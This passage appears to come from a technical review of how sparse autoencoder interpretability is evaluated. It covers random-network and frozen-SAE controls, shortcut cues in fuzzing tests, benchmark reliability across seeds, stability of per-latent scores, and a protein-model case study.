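The first version of the paper, from January 2025, was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. In it, Heap and colleagues concluded that SAEs may provide only limited insight into what a network has learned to compute. For ICLR 2026, they changed the title to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The main experiment stayed the same, but the conclusion is now about evaluation, namely that high average scores do not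 guarantee that latents reflect learned computation. They say explicitly that they are not claiming SAEs fail to find learned features in trained networks.

The later claim fits the evidence better, since the entropy measurements in both versions show that SAEs found more complex latents in trained networks than in random ones. The new title is still slightly too strong, because the abstract limits the result to "many settings".

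### Freezing parts of an SAE

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made the SAE partly random. An SAE's encoder decides how active each latent is, and its decoder holds the direction that each active latent adds to the reconstruction. They trained three restricted versions as controls:

- Frozen decoder: the directions are random and stay fixed. The encoder learns as usual.
- Frozen encoder: each latent reads a fixed random direction. Training sets only its threshold and the decoder.
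- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The encoder learns as usual.

The paper's abstract reports that these versions match fully trained SAEs on descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The table shows the results behind the probing and editing scores, which are for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, an average of 160 active at once, in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. Probing is SAEBench's sparse probing test with a single latent, where guessing gives 0.50, and editing is SAEBench's RAVEL test.

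| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The abstract takes its probing score from the frozen decoder and its editing score from the soft-frozen one, but no single version matches the trained SAE on both. Korznikov and colleagues drew the frozen decoder's random directions with the same covariance as the real activations, so the directions contain some information about the network. With uniformly random directions, the probing score fell to 0.67.

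The editing score averages two parts, whether the target fact changes and whether the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would get about 0 for the first and 1 for the second, or about 0.5 overall, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is barely better than no edit. In layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51–0.53, which left almost no room for a random version to do worse.

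Korznikov and colleagues also tested for significance, using three training runs per version. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. "Match" therefore overstates the result, although many of the gaps are small enough to be worrying.

To produce the description scores, GPT-4o mini described 200 latents from each SAE, then judged which of 100 texts activated each latent. Half of the texts did activate it and half were random. The soft-frozen SAE averaged 0.88, so the 0.87 in the abstract is probably also for that SAE. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

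A latent's description covers what activates it, which depends only on the encoder. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn sensible patterns of activity, so it isn't surprising that descriptions of those latents score well. Only freezing the encoder makes the patterns themselves random, and in that case the description score did distinguish the random SAE from the trained one. Still, nearly a third of the random directions got fairly good descriptions, which fits the older finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that the top sentences for random directions in BERT usually share a pattern.

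### How random is a soft-frozen SAE?

A cosine of 0.8 sounds close to the starting point, but it leaves a lot of freedom. If **r** is the random start and **u** is any direction at right angles to it, the rule allows the direction

**d** = 0.8**r** + 0.6**u**.

This has length 1, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and its cosine with **u** is 0.6. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's layer, two random directions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent's cosine with a concept's direction can therefore be about 30 times as large as a random direction's.

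Korznikov and colleagues argue instead that the restriction rules out learning. They calculate a chance of less than 1 in 10³¹⁵ that a given concept's direction has a cosine of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 starting directions. But this only rules out a near-exact match, and a latent with a cosine of 0.6 to the concept may still be useful.

They also tried stricter limits. The first row below shows the frozen decoder with evenly drawn directions, and the last shows the fully trained SAE. The values in the second column follow from the geometry above.

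| Minimum cosine with the start | Highest cosine with a direction at right angles | Explained variance | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| no limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Both scores rise most between the first two rows, as soon as the directions can move at all. What the SAE learns within the limit seems to matter a great deal, so the soft-frozen version is better described as a restricted SAE than as a random one.

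Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 because ordinary SAEs also stay near their starting points early in training. After a tenth of the training, one had reached an explained variance of 0.82, out of a final 0.86, and its directions still had cosines of around 0.8 with their starting points. They take this as a sign that SAEs mostly make small adjustments to random directions. But if ordinary SAEs behave this way, a soft-frozen SAE is hardly different from an ordinary one, and their similar scores are little evidence of whether either has learned anything.

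### A test with known features

In a real network nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each data point from about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, with an average of 20 active at once, to match the data. They counted a true direction as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

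When all 3,200 directions were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the directions. In a more realistic version, where some directions were far more common than others, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance. BatchTopK recovered 297 directions (9%) and JumpReLU recovered 225 (7%), nearly all of them among the most common.

The test shows clearly that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features. It is less clear that real SAEs miss 91% of a network's features, because the artificial data are very crowded. In 100 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in magnitude. Even if someone knew all the true directions and measured each one's strength by taking its dot product with the data, the 20 active directions would add noise of about √20 × 0.1 = 0.45 to every measurement. Around 40 inactive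 directions would appear stronger than 1, the typical strength of an active one. With 160 random directions active out of 73,728 in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the same calculation gives only about five. This comparison is rough, because real features are not random directions of equal strength, but it suggests that the artificial task is harder than the real one in this respect. Korznikov and colleagues point out that the artificial task is also easier in one way, because its features occur independently of each other.

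The revised version of the paper, listed for ICML 2026, reports that three of four designs recovered 7–9% of the features and that the fourth, TopK, recovered more. TopK also did best on a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active latents, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31–0.44 for the others. On Gemma's activations, however, the frozen versions of TopK were about as competitive as those of the other designs, so its advantage may not carry over to real networks.

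Korznikov and colleagues, like Heap and colleagues, changed their conclusion between versions of their paper. In February 2026, they wrote that SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms, and a summary posted with the paper called SAEs "barely better than random baselines". In the revised paper, they describe the findings as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs.

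### Counting marks instead of reading

Chen asked whether someone could pass the tests without reading the description. Chen mainly used fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia for an SAE on GPT-2 small. Each test has 20 texts that activate a latent and five that don't.

The software that prepared these texts places the marks as follows:

1. In an activating text, mark every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that text.
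2. Count the tokens with any activation above zero in each activating text, take the average, and round it up to get *n*.
3. In every text that doesn't activate the latent, mark *n* tokens.

Suppose an activating text has an activation of 10 on one token and 2 on the next. Only the first token reaches 30% of the maximum, so the text gets one mark, but both tokens count towards *n*. If the activating texts average 1.6 active tokens, *n* is 2, and every inactive text gets two marks.

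The test for latent 24047 follows this pattern. The 20 activating texts have one mark each, and the other five have two each. Answering "no" to texts with exactly two marks and "yes" to the rest gets all 25 right, whether the description is "days of the week", "airplanes" or blank.

Across 1,001 tests of 500 random latents, this counting rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that had read the descriptions averaged 0.838. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Chen gives the rule the value of *n*, which the language models didn't have. A second rule, which uses only the marks in the whole test and answers "yes" to any text with fewer marks than the maximum, scored 0.905. Chen found this rule after looking at the data, then fixed it before testing it on 500 new latents, where it scored 0.902 against 0.844 for the language models. On 27 tests of a Gemma SAE,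 its lead over the language models was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

The stored results don't include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them by running the software again. The order of the texts also depends on the software's random numbers, and the reconstructed order matched the stored order in all 2,030 tests. This makes the reconstruction convincing, although nobody outside Neuronpedia can confirm which version of the software Neuronpedia used.

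Other test sets contain similar clues:

- In the same GPT-2 data, 91% of the activating texts have their highest activation on the ninth of 17 tokens. A rule that says "yes" whenever that token has a mark scored 0.979.
- EleutherAI's current software always marks the same position in inactive texts. A rule based on that position scored 0.978.
- OpenAI's files for its 2023 simulation tests list the five most activating excerpts first. For 400 neurons, predicting an activation of 1 throughout those five and 0 elsewhere gave an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 never saw this order, so it could not have used the clue.

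SAEBench uses detection, which shows texts without marks, so no rule about marks can work there.

### Do language models use the clues?

A test that someone can pass by counting marks is badly built, but language models' scores on it may still be sound if the models don't count. Chen checked whether they do by replacing the marks in the inactive texts with sets of marks taken from activating ones. The counting rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499, which is chance, while Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001. Gemma 3 27B scored slightly higher after the replacement, though a quarter of its answers were unusable.

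Some evidence suggests that Gemini 2.0 Flash used a different clue, the mark on the central token. It accepted activating texts 24 percentage points less often when that token had no mark. Texts without the mark could also be harder to judge, but Llama's acceptance rate on the same texts fell by only four points.

These results make it unlikely that the clues explain the findings of Heap and colleagues. That team used EleutherAI's tests, but their scorer was also Llama 3.1 70B. Their noise control scored low, even though the software prepared its texts in the same way. Korznikov and colleagues used detection, which has no marks.

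Chen then built a set of texts without the position clue, by cutting 64-token passages at random points around a latent's activity and adding random passages. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. It rated from 0 to 9 how well each token fits the description, and Chen correlated the ratings with the real activations. Over 49 latents the average correlation was 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled between latents. An open model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.194 and 0.019. Both therefore used the descriptions. (The 0.331 is a correlation on a simulation task, so it can't be compared with the 0.969 for counting marks.)

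Chen acknowledges not having shown that any published ranking of SAEs or describing methods is wrong. Chen could retest only one published comparison, between a larger and a smaller SAE on Gemma 2 9B, with median fuzzing scores of 0.76 and 0.73. Removing the clues changed the gap between them by only 0.004, but Chen's rerun had not reproduced the larger SAE's lead even with the clues included.

A planned test also found no sign that the clues reorder latents. This is weak evidence, because the test detected nothing in 200 trials in which Chen deliberately added a clue to half of the latents. The added clue raised the scores without changing the ranking much, so nobody knows whether the test would detect a real reordering.

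### What a high score on a random network means

The metrics are too weak in some ways. A tiny SAE got the same description scores as a large one, and vague descriptions passed when the inactive texts were chosen at random. But the metrics do measure something. Shuffled descriptions scored close to zero in Chen's experiment and close to chance in the earlier fuzzing tests by Paulo and colleagues, and the noise control and the frozen encoder both scored badly.

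A better explanation of Heap and colleagues' main result is that random networks do have units that are easy to describe. If a latent is active only on "tasks", then "the word 'tasks'" is a correct description. It should get a high score whether or not the network has learned anything, so it is a mistake to treat that score as evidence of learning.

The regularities that make such units describable come largely from the text, where the same words recur and each word always enters the network as the same vector. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) makes a related argument about descriptions of single weights. It separates real differences between the weights' scores from changes caused by the choice of test text. Real differences made up 85–90% of the variation in networks trained to have few non-zero weights, but barely half in an ordinary trained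 network. The paper concludes that the ordinary network's apparent interpretability comes largely from the text. However, stable scores do not prove that a network has learned anything, because a random network's latent for "tasks" would score well on almost any text.

The right control therefore depends on the claim. To show that a description predicts when a unit is active, researchers should compare it with shuffled descriptions and with rules that ignore descriptions, as Chen recommends. To show that the network learned the concept, they also need to compare it with a random network, preferably using a measure such as entropy that separates single words from broader ideas. To show that the SAE's own training made the difference, they need to compare it with an SAE whose encoder is frozen, which is a stricter test for descriptions than a soft-frozen decoder.

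### Seven years after the heat maps

Adebayo and colleagues randomised an image network in 2018 to test heat maps. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues tried the same control on their one-layer language model, and La Rosa and colleagues tried it on image networks. Both groups found that random networks could produce labels or high scores, but each reported this as a check on its own method. The control did not become the main subject of a study of descriptions until 2025, when Heap and colleagues extended it to many layers and model sizes and tested a scoring method already in wide use.

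Similar controls have since begun to appear in research on other properties of SAEs. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every measure of an SAE's stability with the value for random directions. With limited computing power, reconstruction could appear to have stopped improving while the directions from different training runs were still barely more alike than random ones.

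## 2026: Whether scores can be repeated

A metric can pass all the checks in the last two sections and still give a different score the next time someone uses it. Researchers can test whether a result repeats by scoring the same SAE again and comparing the averages, by scoring the same latents again and comparing them one by one, or by training a new SAE on the same data and looking for the same latents. These tests give different results, which explains why two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other. One found that an SAE's average description score hardly changes between runs, and the other found that the ranking of individual latents can be close to random.

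### Scoring the same SAE five times

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the evaluations in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs. Chanin had helped build SAEBench.

In the simplest test, Chanin scored one SAE with about 65,000 latents five times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. The table shows some of the results. Variation is the standard deviation divided by the average.

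| SAEBench score | Average | Variation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Descriptions | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

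The last column gives the threshold for comparing two SAEs that have each been scored once. If a score has a standard deviation of *s* between runs, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of *s*√2. Five runs give only a rough estimate of *s*, so Chanin multiplies that by 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, which gives a threshold of about 3.93*s*. For descriptions, *s* is 0.004, so the threshold is about 0.016.

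The description score is an average over 1,000 random latents, whereas Korznikov and colleagues scored only 200 per SAE. If most of the noise comes from the choice of latents, the threshold for 200 would be √5 times as large, or about 0.036. This exceeds the 0.02 gap between their fully trained and soft-frozen SAEs, although they tested each latent on more texts, which should reduce the noise somewhat.

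Chanin's scores for a smaller SAE were also within 0.012 of SAEBench's published scores on eight of nine measures. The two scores for descriptions were 0.820 and 0.828, so different people can get nearly the same average.

But a steady average may not be good evidence about the SAE. In a smaller test, Chanin shuffled the SAE's decoder, so that each latent added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The description score stayed at 0.79, because it depends only on the encoder. With random weights, the score fell to 0.69, about what a judge would get by answering "inactive" every time. The useful range of scores is therefore narrow, and small errors matter more than a variation of 0.5% suggests.

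### Telling SAEs apart

A benchmark also has to give different scores to SAEs of different quality. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in a single setting, with three random seeds each, and scored them repeatedly during training. Chanin divided the variation in each score into three parts: differences between the four versions, differences between seeds, and changes from one checkpoint to the next. In simulations with pure noise, differences between the versions accounted for more than 20% of the variation in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials.

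Only seven of the 34 scores exceeded that level, and some of these overlap. Three measure reconstruction quality, one is the share of latents that ever activate, two are settings of the 113-dataset probing test, and the last is RAVEL. The description score reached 16%, which is weak evidence of a difference, while changes between checkpoints accounted for 72% of its variation. The four versions may be about equally good, in which case a metric should not separate them. But researchers often choose between SAEs this similar, and most of these scores would give them little help.

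Two of the evaluations, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, did badly in several ways. Both switch off latents and measure the effect on classifiers. In a more varied set of four SAEs, scores on targeted probe perturbation got worse during training for all four when it switched off 50 or more latents. Scores on spurious correlation removal got worse for two of the four, even at its usual setting of ten latents.

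A falling score doesn't prove that a metric is wrong, because some properties of an SAE could get worse with training. Chanin therefore also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. Here it was possible to measure how well each SAE had recovered the true directions, and to compute the rank correlation between that and each benchmark score:

- Sparse probing had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.87 with 16 latents, for concepts that the SAEs were large enough to learn.
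- Targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of about zero with ten latents and 0.60 with 500.
- Spurious correlation removal had a correlation of 0.65 with ten latents and −0.64 with 500. Even with ten, a perfect SAE built from the true directions scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

Chanin recommends dropping both of the tests that switch off latents. The case for this is strongest when the tests switch off many latents, because with only ten, spurious correlation removal tracked the truth about as well as some versions of sparse probing. Matryoshka SAEs had scored best on five of SAEBench's eight measures, including these two tests. The other three still favour Matryoshka, but the evidence for its advantage is weaker than it looked in 2025.

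Chanin could not check the description score in this way, because artificial directions have no meaning that a language model could put into words.

### Scoring the same latent again

In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues asked whether single latents keep their scores when a researcher changes something that should not matter. They took one SAE for Pythia-160M and one for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual language model, and scored about 250 latents from each by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity (whether the texts that activate a latent most contain the described concept). They varied four things:

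- The corpus: the Pile and C4, which are both general web text, Wikipedia, or computer code from GitHub.
- The draw: five random sets of ten texts, taken from the 100 that activate the latent most.
- The explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- The wording: the original description or one of three paraphrases.

To measure how well the scores held up, they used the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between latents:

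ICC = *σ*²(between latents) / [*σ*²(between latents) + *σ*²(within latents)]

Suppose three latents get scores on one draw of texts, and then on a second draw from either a steady or an unsteady metric.

| Latent | First draw | Second draw, steady metric | Second draw, unsteady metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

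For the steady metric, the variances of the three latents' pairs of scores are 0.02, 0 and 0.02, so the average variance within latents is 0.013. The latents' mean scores are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, which have a variance of 0.09. Some of that variance is noise, because each mean comes from only two scores. Subtracting half of 0.013 corrects for this and gives a variance between latents of 0.083. The ICC is 0.083/(0.083 + 0.013) = 0.86.

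For the unsteady metric, the variance within latents is 0.16 and the variance of the means is 0.04. Subtracting half of 0.16 from 0.04 leaves −0.04, so the ICC is −0.04/(−0.04 + 0.16) = −0.33. A true variance can't be negative, so a result like this means that the latents differ no more than noise alone would make them. The average is 0.5 every time, so it doesn't show this problem.

By convention, an ICC of at least 0.75 is good and one below 0.50 is poor. Each cell below gives the result for Pythia, then Apertus.

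| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Changing the texts affected scores a great deal, while paraphrasing a description had little effect except in fuzzing. A low ICC between corpora can be legitimate, since a latent that responds to program comments will rarely activate on Wikipedia. But the Pile and C4 are both web text, and under simulation the ten highest-scoring latents on each overlapped less than two random sets of ten would.

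The small number of texts is part of the reason. Detection used ten active and ten inactive texts, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05, which was also the typical spread between latents. Paulo and colleagues had used 200 texts per latent, which cuts this kind of noise to about a third. The fuzzing results are weak evidence about fuzzing in general, because it averaged only 0.51–0.57 here, close to chance. The median accuracy in Paulo and colleagues' original study was 76%, so the 2026 version probably wasn't working properly.

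### An average that moved

Van der Ben and colleagues write that average scores are stable across most conditions, but their appendix shows an exception that changes how the simulation results should be read. Latent 2208 in the Pythia SAE got nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, on all five draws, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The table lists these scores beside the averages for all latents.

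| Draw | Simulation, latent 2208 | Simulation, all Pythia latents | Simulation, all Apertus latents | Detection, all Pythia latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 4 | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| 5 | −0.18 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.62 |

If each draw selected texts separately for each latent, random differences would mostly average out. With about 240 latents and a standard deviation of around 0.3, the average score should change by about 0.02 between draws. It changed by more than 0.6, and in almost the same way for two unrelated networks. Most likely, each draw used the same random choices for every latent, for example the 3rd, 17th and 40th strongest texts, and some of these selections suit the simulation test much better than others.

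This affects the paper's best-known figure. According to its text, the draw accounts for 59% of the variation in simulation scores on Pythia and the design of the SAE for less than 7%, though a table in the appendix gives 50% and 2%. If the draws shared their random choices, much of that percentage comes from five particular selections of texts, and another five could give a different figure. The paper also adds up four sources to get its total for "pipeline choices", then compares that total with a single source. For detection on Apertus, the same table gives nearly equal figures, 15% for the SAE's design and 17% for the draw.

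The finding about rankings is safer, because a shift that affects all latents equally does not change their order. On Pythia, lists of the ten "most interpretable" latents from two different draws shared an average of about 0.3 latents under simulation, compared with 0.4 expected by chance.

Results that the paper doesn't emphasise also give good evidence for the main conclusion. Four of the experiments on Apertus use the same SAE, corpus and explainer. The SAE's average simulation score was 0.67 in one of them and 0.49–0.53 in the other three, perhaps because they included different latents. The three SAE designs that van der Ben and colleagues compared on Apertus averaged 0.51, 0.64 and 0.68. The designs therefore differed by about as much as two measurements of the same SAE.

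### Why the two studies can both be right

Chanin averaged scores over 1,000 latents, which shrinks independent noise by a factor of √1,000, or about 32. When every run used the same latents, the average had a standard deviation of 0.002. Each latent's score could therefore have varied by about 0.06 between runs, nearly as much as changing one of the 14 answers in SAEBench's test would change it.

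For detection, which SAEBench uses, the studies agree that averages are repeatable but scores for single latents are not. Van der Ben and colleagues' averages stayed between 0.60 and 0.63 on both networks over the five draws, while the ICC for single latents was 0.18 or less. An average over many latents can therefore support a comparison between two clearly different SAEs. The same data can't show which latents have good descriptions, which people need to know when they use latents to steer a model or trace its workings. The simulation scores were unsteady both on average and for single latents.

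### Training the SAE again

Even perfectly repeatable scores would apply to only one SAE. An SAE's training starts from random numbers, and in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs that differed only in those numbers. According to Chanin's summary, only about 30% of the latents appeared in both SAEs.

Retraining an SAE with a different seed can also change its benchmark scores more than changing its design does. In sparse probing with one latent, the training seed accounted for 71% of the variation in scores among Chanin's Matryoshka SAEs, while the setting under study accounted for 5%. Researchers who train each design only once could easily mistake the effect of a lucky seed for a better design.

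A latent that appears in only one training run may still have a correct description, such as "active on legal citations", that holds every time someone tests it. But the latent is weaker evidence that the network itself uses such a unit, because another SAE that reconstructs the activations equally well may divide them up differently.

Researchers might use recurrence across training runs to decide which latents to study. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tried this in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, on a model that predicts the shapes of proteins from their amino acids. They trained SAEs with three seeds and paired each latent's direction with its closest match from each of the other two seeds. A latent's stability is its average cosine similarity with these matches. They then gave 141 latents an intruder test, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the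 one protein fragment out of five that didn't activate the latent. A latent passed if Claude was right at least half the time.

| Latents tested | Number | Passed | Tests per passing latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 141 | 17 | 8.3 |
| Stability of at least 0.5 | 17 | 9 | 1.9 |
| Mostly active on one amino acid | 25 | 14 | 1.8 |

Choosing latents by stability cut the number of tests per success by a factor of 4.4 and found nine of the 17 passing latents. But the filter in the last row did better and needs only one SAE. It keeps latents for which at least half of the active positions hold the same amino acid. Jedryszek and Crook thought of this filter after seeing the results on these latents, so it needs a test on new ones.

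Claude, the judge, found the intruder 34% of the time, while a rule that looked only at which amino acids were marked found it 36% of the time. Passing the test therefore mostly meant that a latent repeatedly marks the same amino acid, and such latents also tend to recur across SAEs. Among the latents that best matched known concepts, 56% of those for amino acids appeared in all three SAEs, compared with 15% of those for biological functions.

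The stability filter therefore lost some of the most interesting latents. It discarded four of the five that marked functional sites. Three of these marked places where proteins bind zinc, and the fourth marked a histidine in a motif typical of kinases, a family of enzymes. Database records supported all four descriptions, so a latent that fails to recur is not necessarily noise. Jedryszek and Crook also checked whether other SAEs had stored the same information across a small group of latents instead of one. They found no sign of this, but they checked only five examples.

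The savings are also smaller than they appear, because testing all 141 latents cost $28.76 and training two more SAEs would probably cost more. Jedryszek and Crook chose to study rarely active latents after an earlier comparison had found no benefit from stability.

### What gets in the way of a rerun

Most description scores since 2023 depend on a commercial language model as explainer, scorer or both. Once a company withdraws that model, nobody can repeat the score exactly, and using a replacement can change the score a great deal, as happened when Choi and colleagues switched simulators. A paper may also name its model too vaguely for readers to identify it. Van der Ben and colleagues call their scorer "Gemini Flash", which is the name of several models.

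Small settings can affect scores as much as the choice of model. Jedryszek and Crook first limited Claude's answers to 16 tokens, and it found the intruder in 17% of trials on latents with known meanings, slightly below chance. With a limit of 512 tokens, it found the intruder in 97% of trials. A reader who knew the model and the prompt but not the 16-token limit could have concluded that the latents were meaningless.

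Missing records cause subtler errors. Chen had to reconstruct the marks in Neuronpedia's tests because the stored results left them out. Jedryszek and Crook report that in an earlier analysis they mistakenly matched Claude's answers to test items rebuilt with an outdated version of their software. They found a significant difference between trials in which the intruder fragment really was inactive and trials in which it was not. The difference was no longer significant when they used the items Claude had actually seen.

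Chanin had to patch the code because every RAVEL run failed with a newer version of a standard programming library.

Computing time and fees explain some of the single runs, but not all. Chanin's repeated scoring covered four SAEs, with five runs each, and took about 40 hours on one graphics processor and $30 in fees for the description test. Training an SAE takes much longer than scoring it once. Each of the four more varied SAEs took about 12 hours to train, so Chanin used only one seed for them.

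### A checklist and its gaps

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that every paper with description scores should report five things:

- The corpus: its name, size and subject matter.
- The sampling: how many activating examples the test used, and how the researchers chose them.
- The draws: how many independent ones there were. A paper with only one should say so as a limitation.
- The explainer: the model's name and version.
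- The stability: at least one measure, such as the ICC or the overlap between top-ten lists.

They also suggest a quick check before interpreting a difference in scores: repeating the test on several draws. The ICC should be at least 0.5, and the lists of the best latents should overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. The second requirement is very lenient, because with 240 latents, two top-ten lists that share only one latent overlap at more than twice the chance level.

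The list would have made many of the comparisons in earlier sections easier to judge, but it leaves out the scorer. Van der Ben and colleagues kept their scorer fixed and didn't study its effect, although they cite work showing that the scorer matters. A fuller list would add the scorer's exact version and settings, the number of training seeds, and a public copy of the test items with the scorer's answers. The saved items and answers would remain useful even after a company withdrew the model.

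There is little sign so far that papers are adopting the checklist, though few have had time to respond to it. Jedryszek and Crook don't cite it, but they still report their corpus, sampling and model version, and they ran between 24 and 54 trials on each latent.

### What the reviews of 2026 ask for

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* defines reproducibility as more than a stable score. A method should also find the same mechanism in repeated runs, and its interpretation should still hold on inputs unlike those that produced it. The paper describes a latent for refusing requests that researchers had found using chat conversations. The latent did not carry over to ordinary web text in the same model, which repeated sampling from the chat data would not have revealed.

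*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability from November, lists the instability of latents across seeds among the failures of SAEs, and evaluation among the field's open problems. It describes evaluation standards as still evolving. The two reviews are not fully independent, since Barez worked on both. The survey's accompanying notebooks, which combine text with runnable code, reproduce key findings from the methods it covers.
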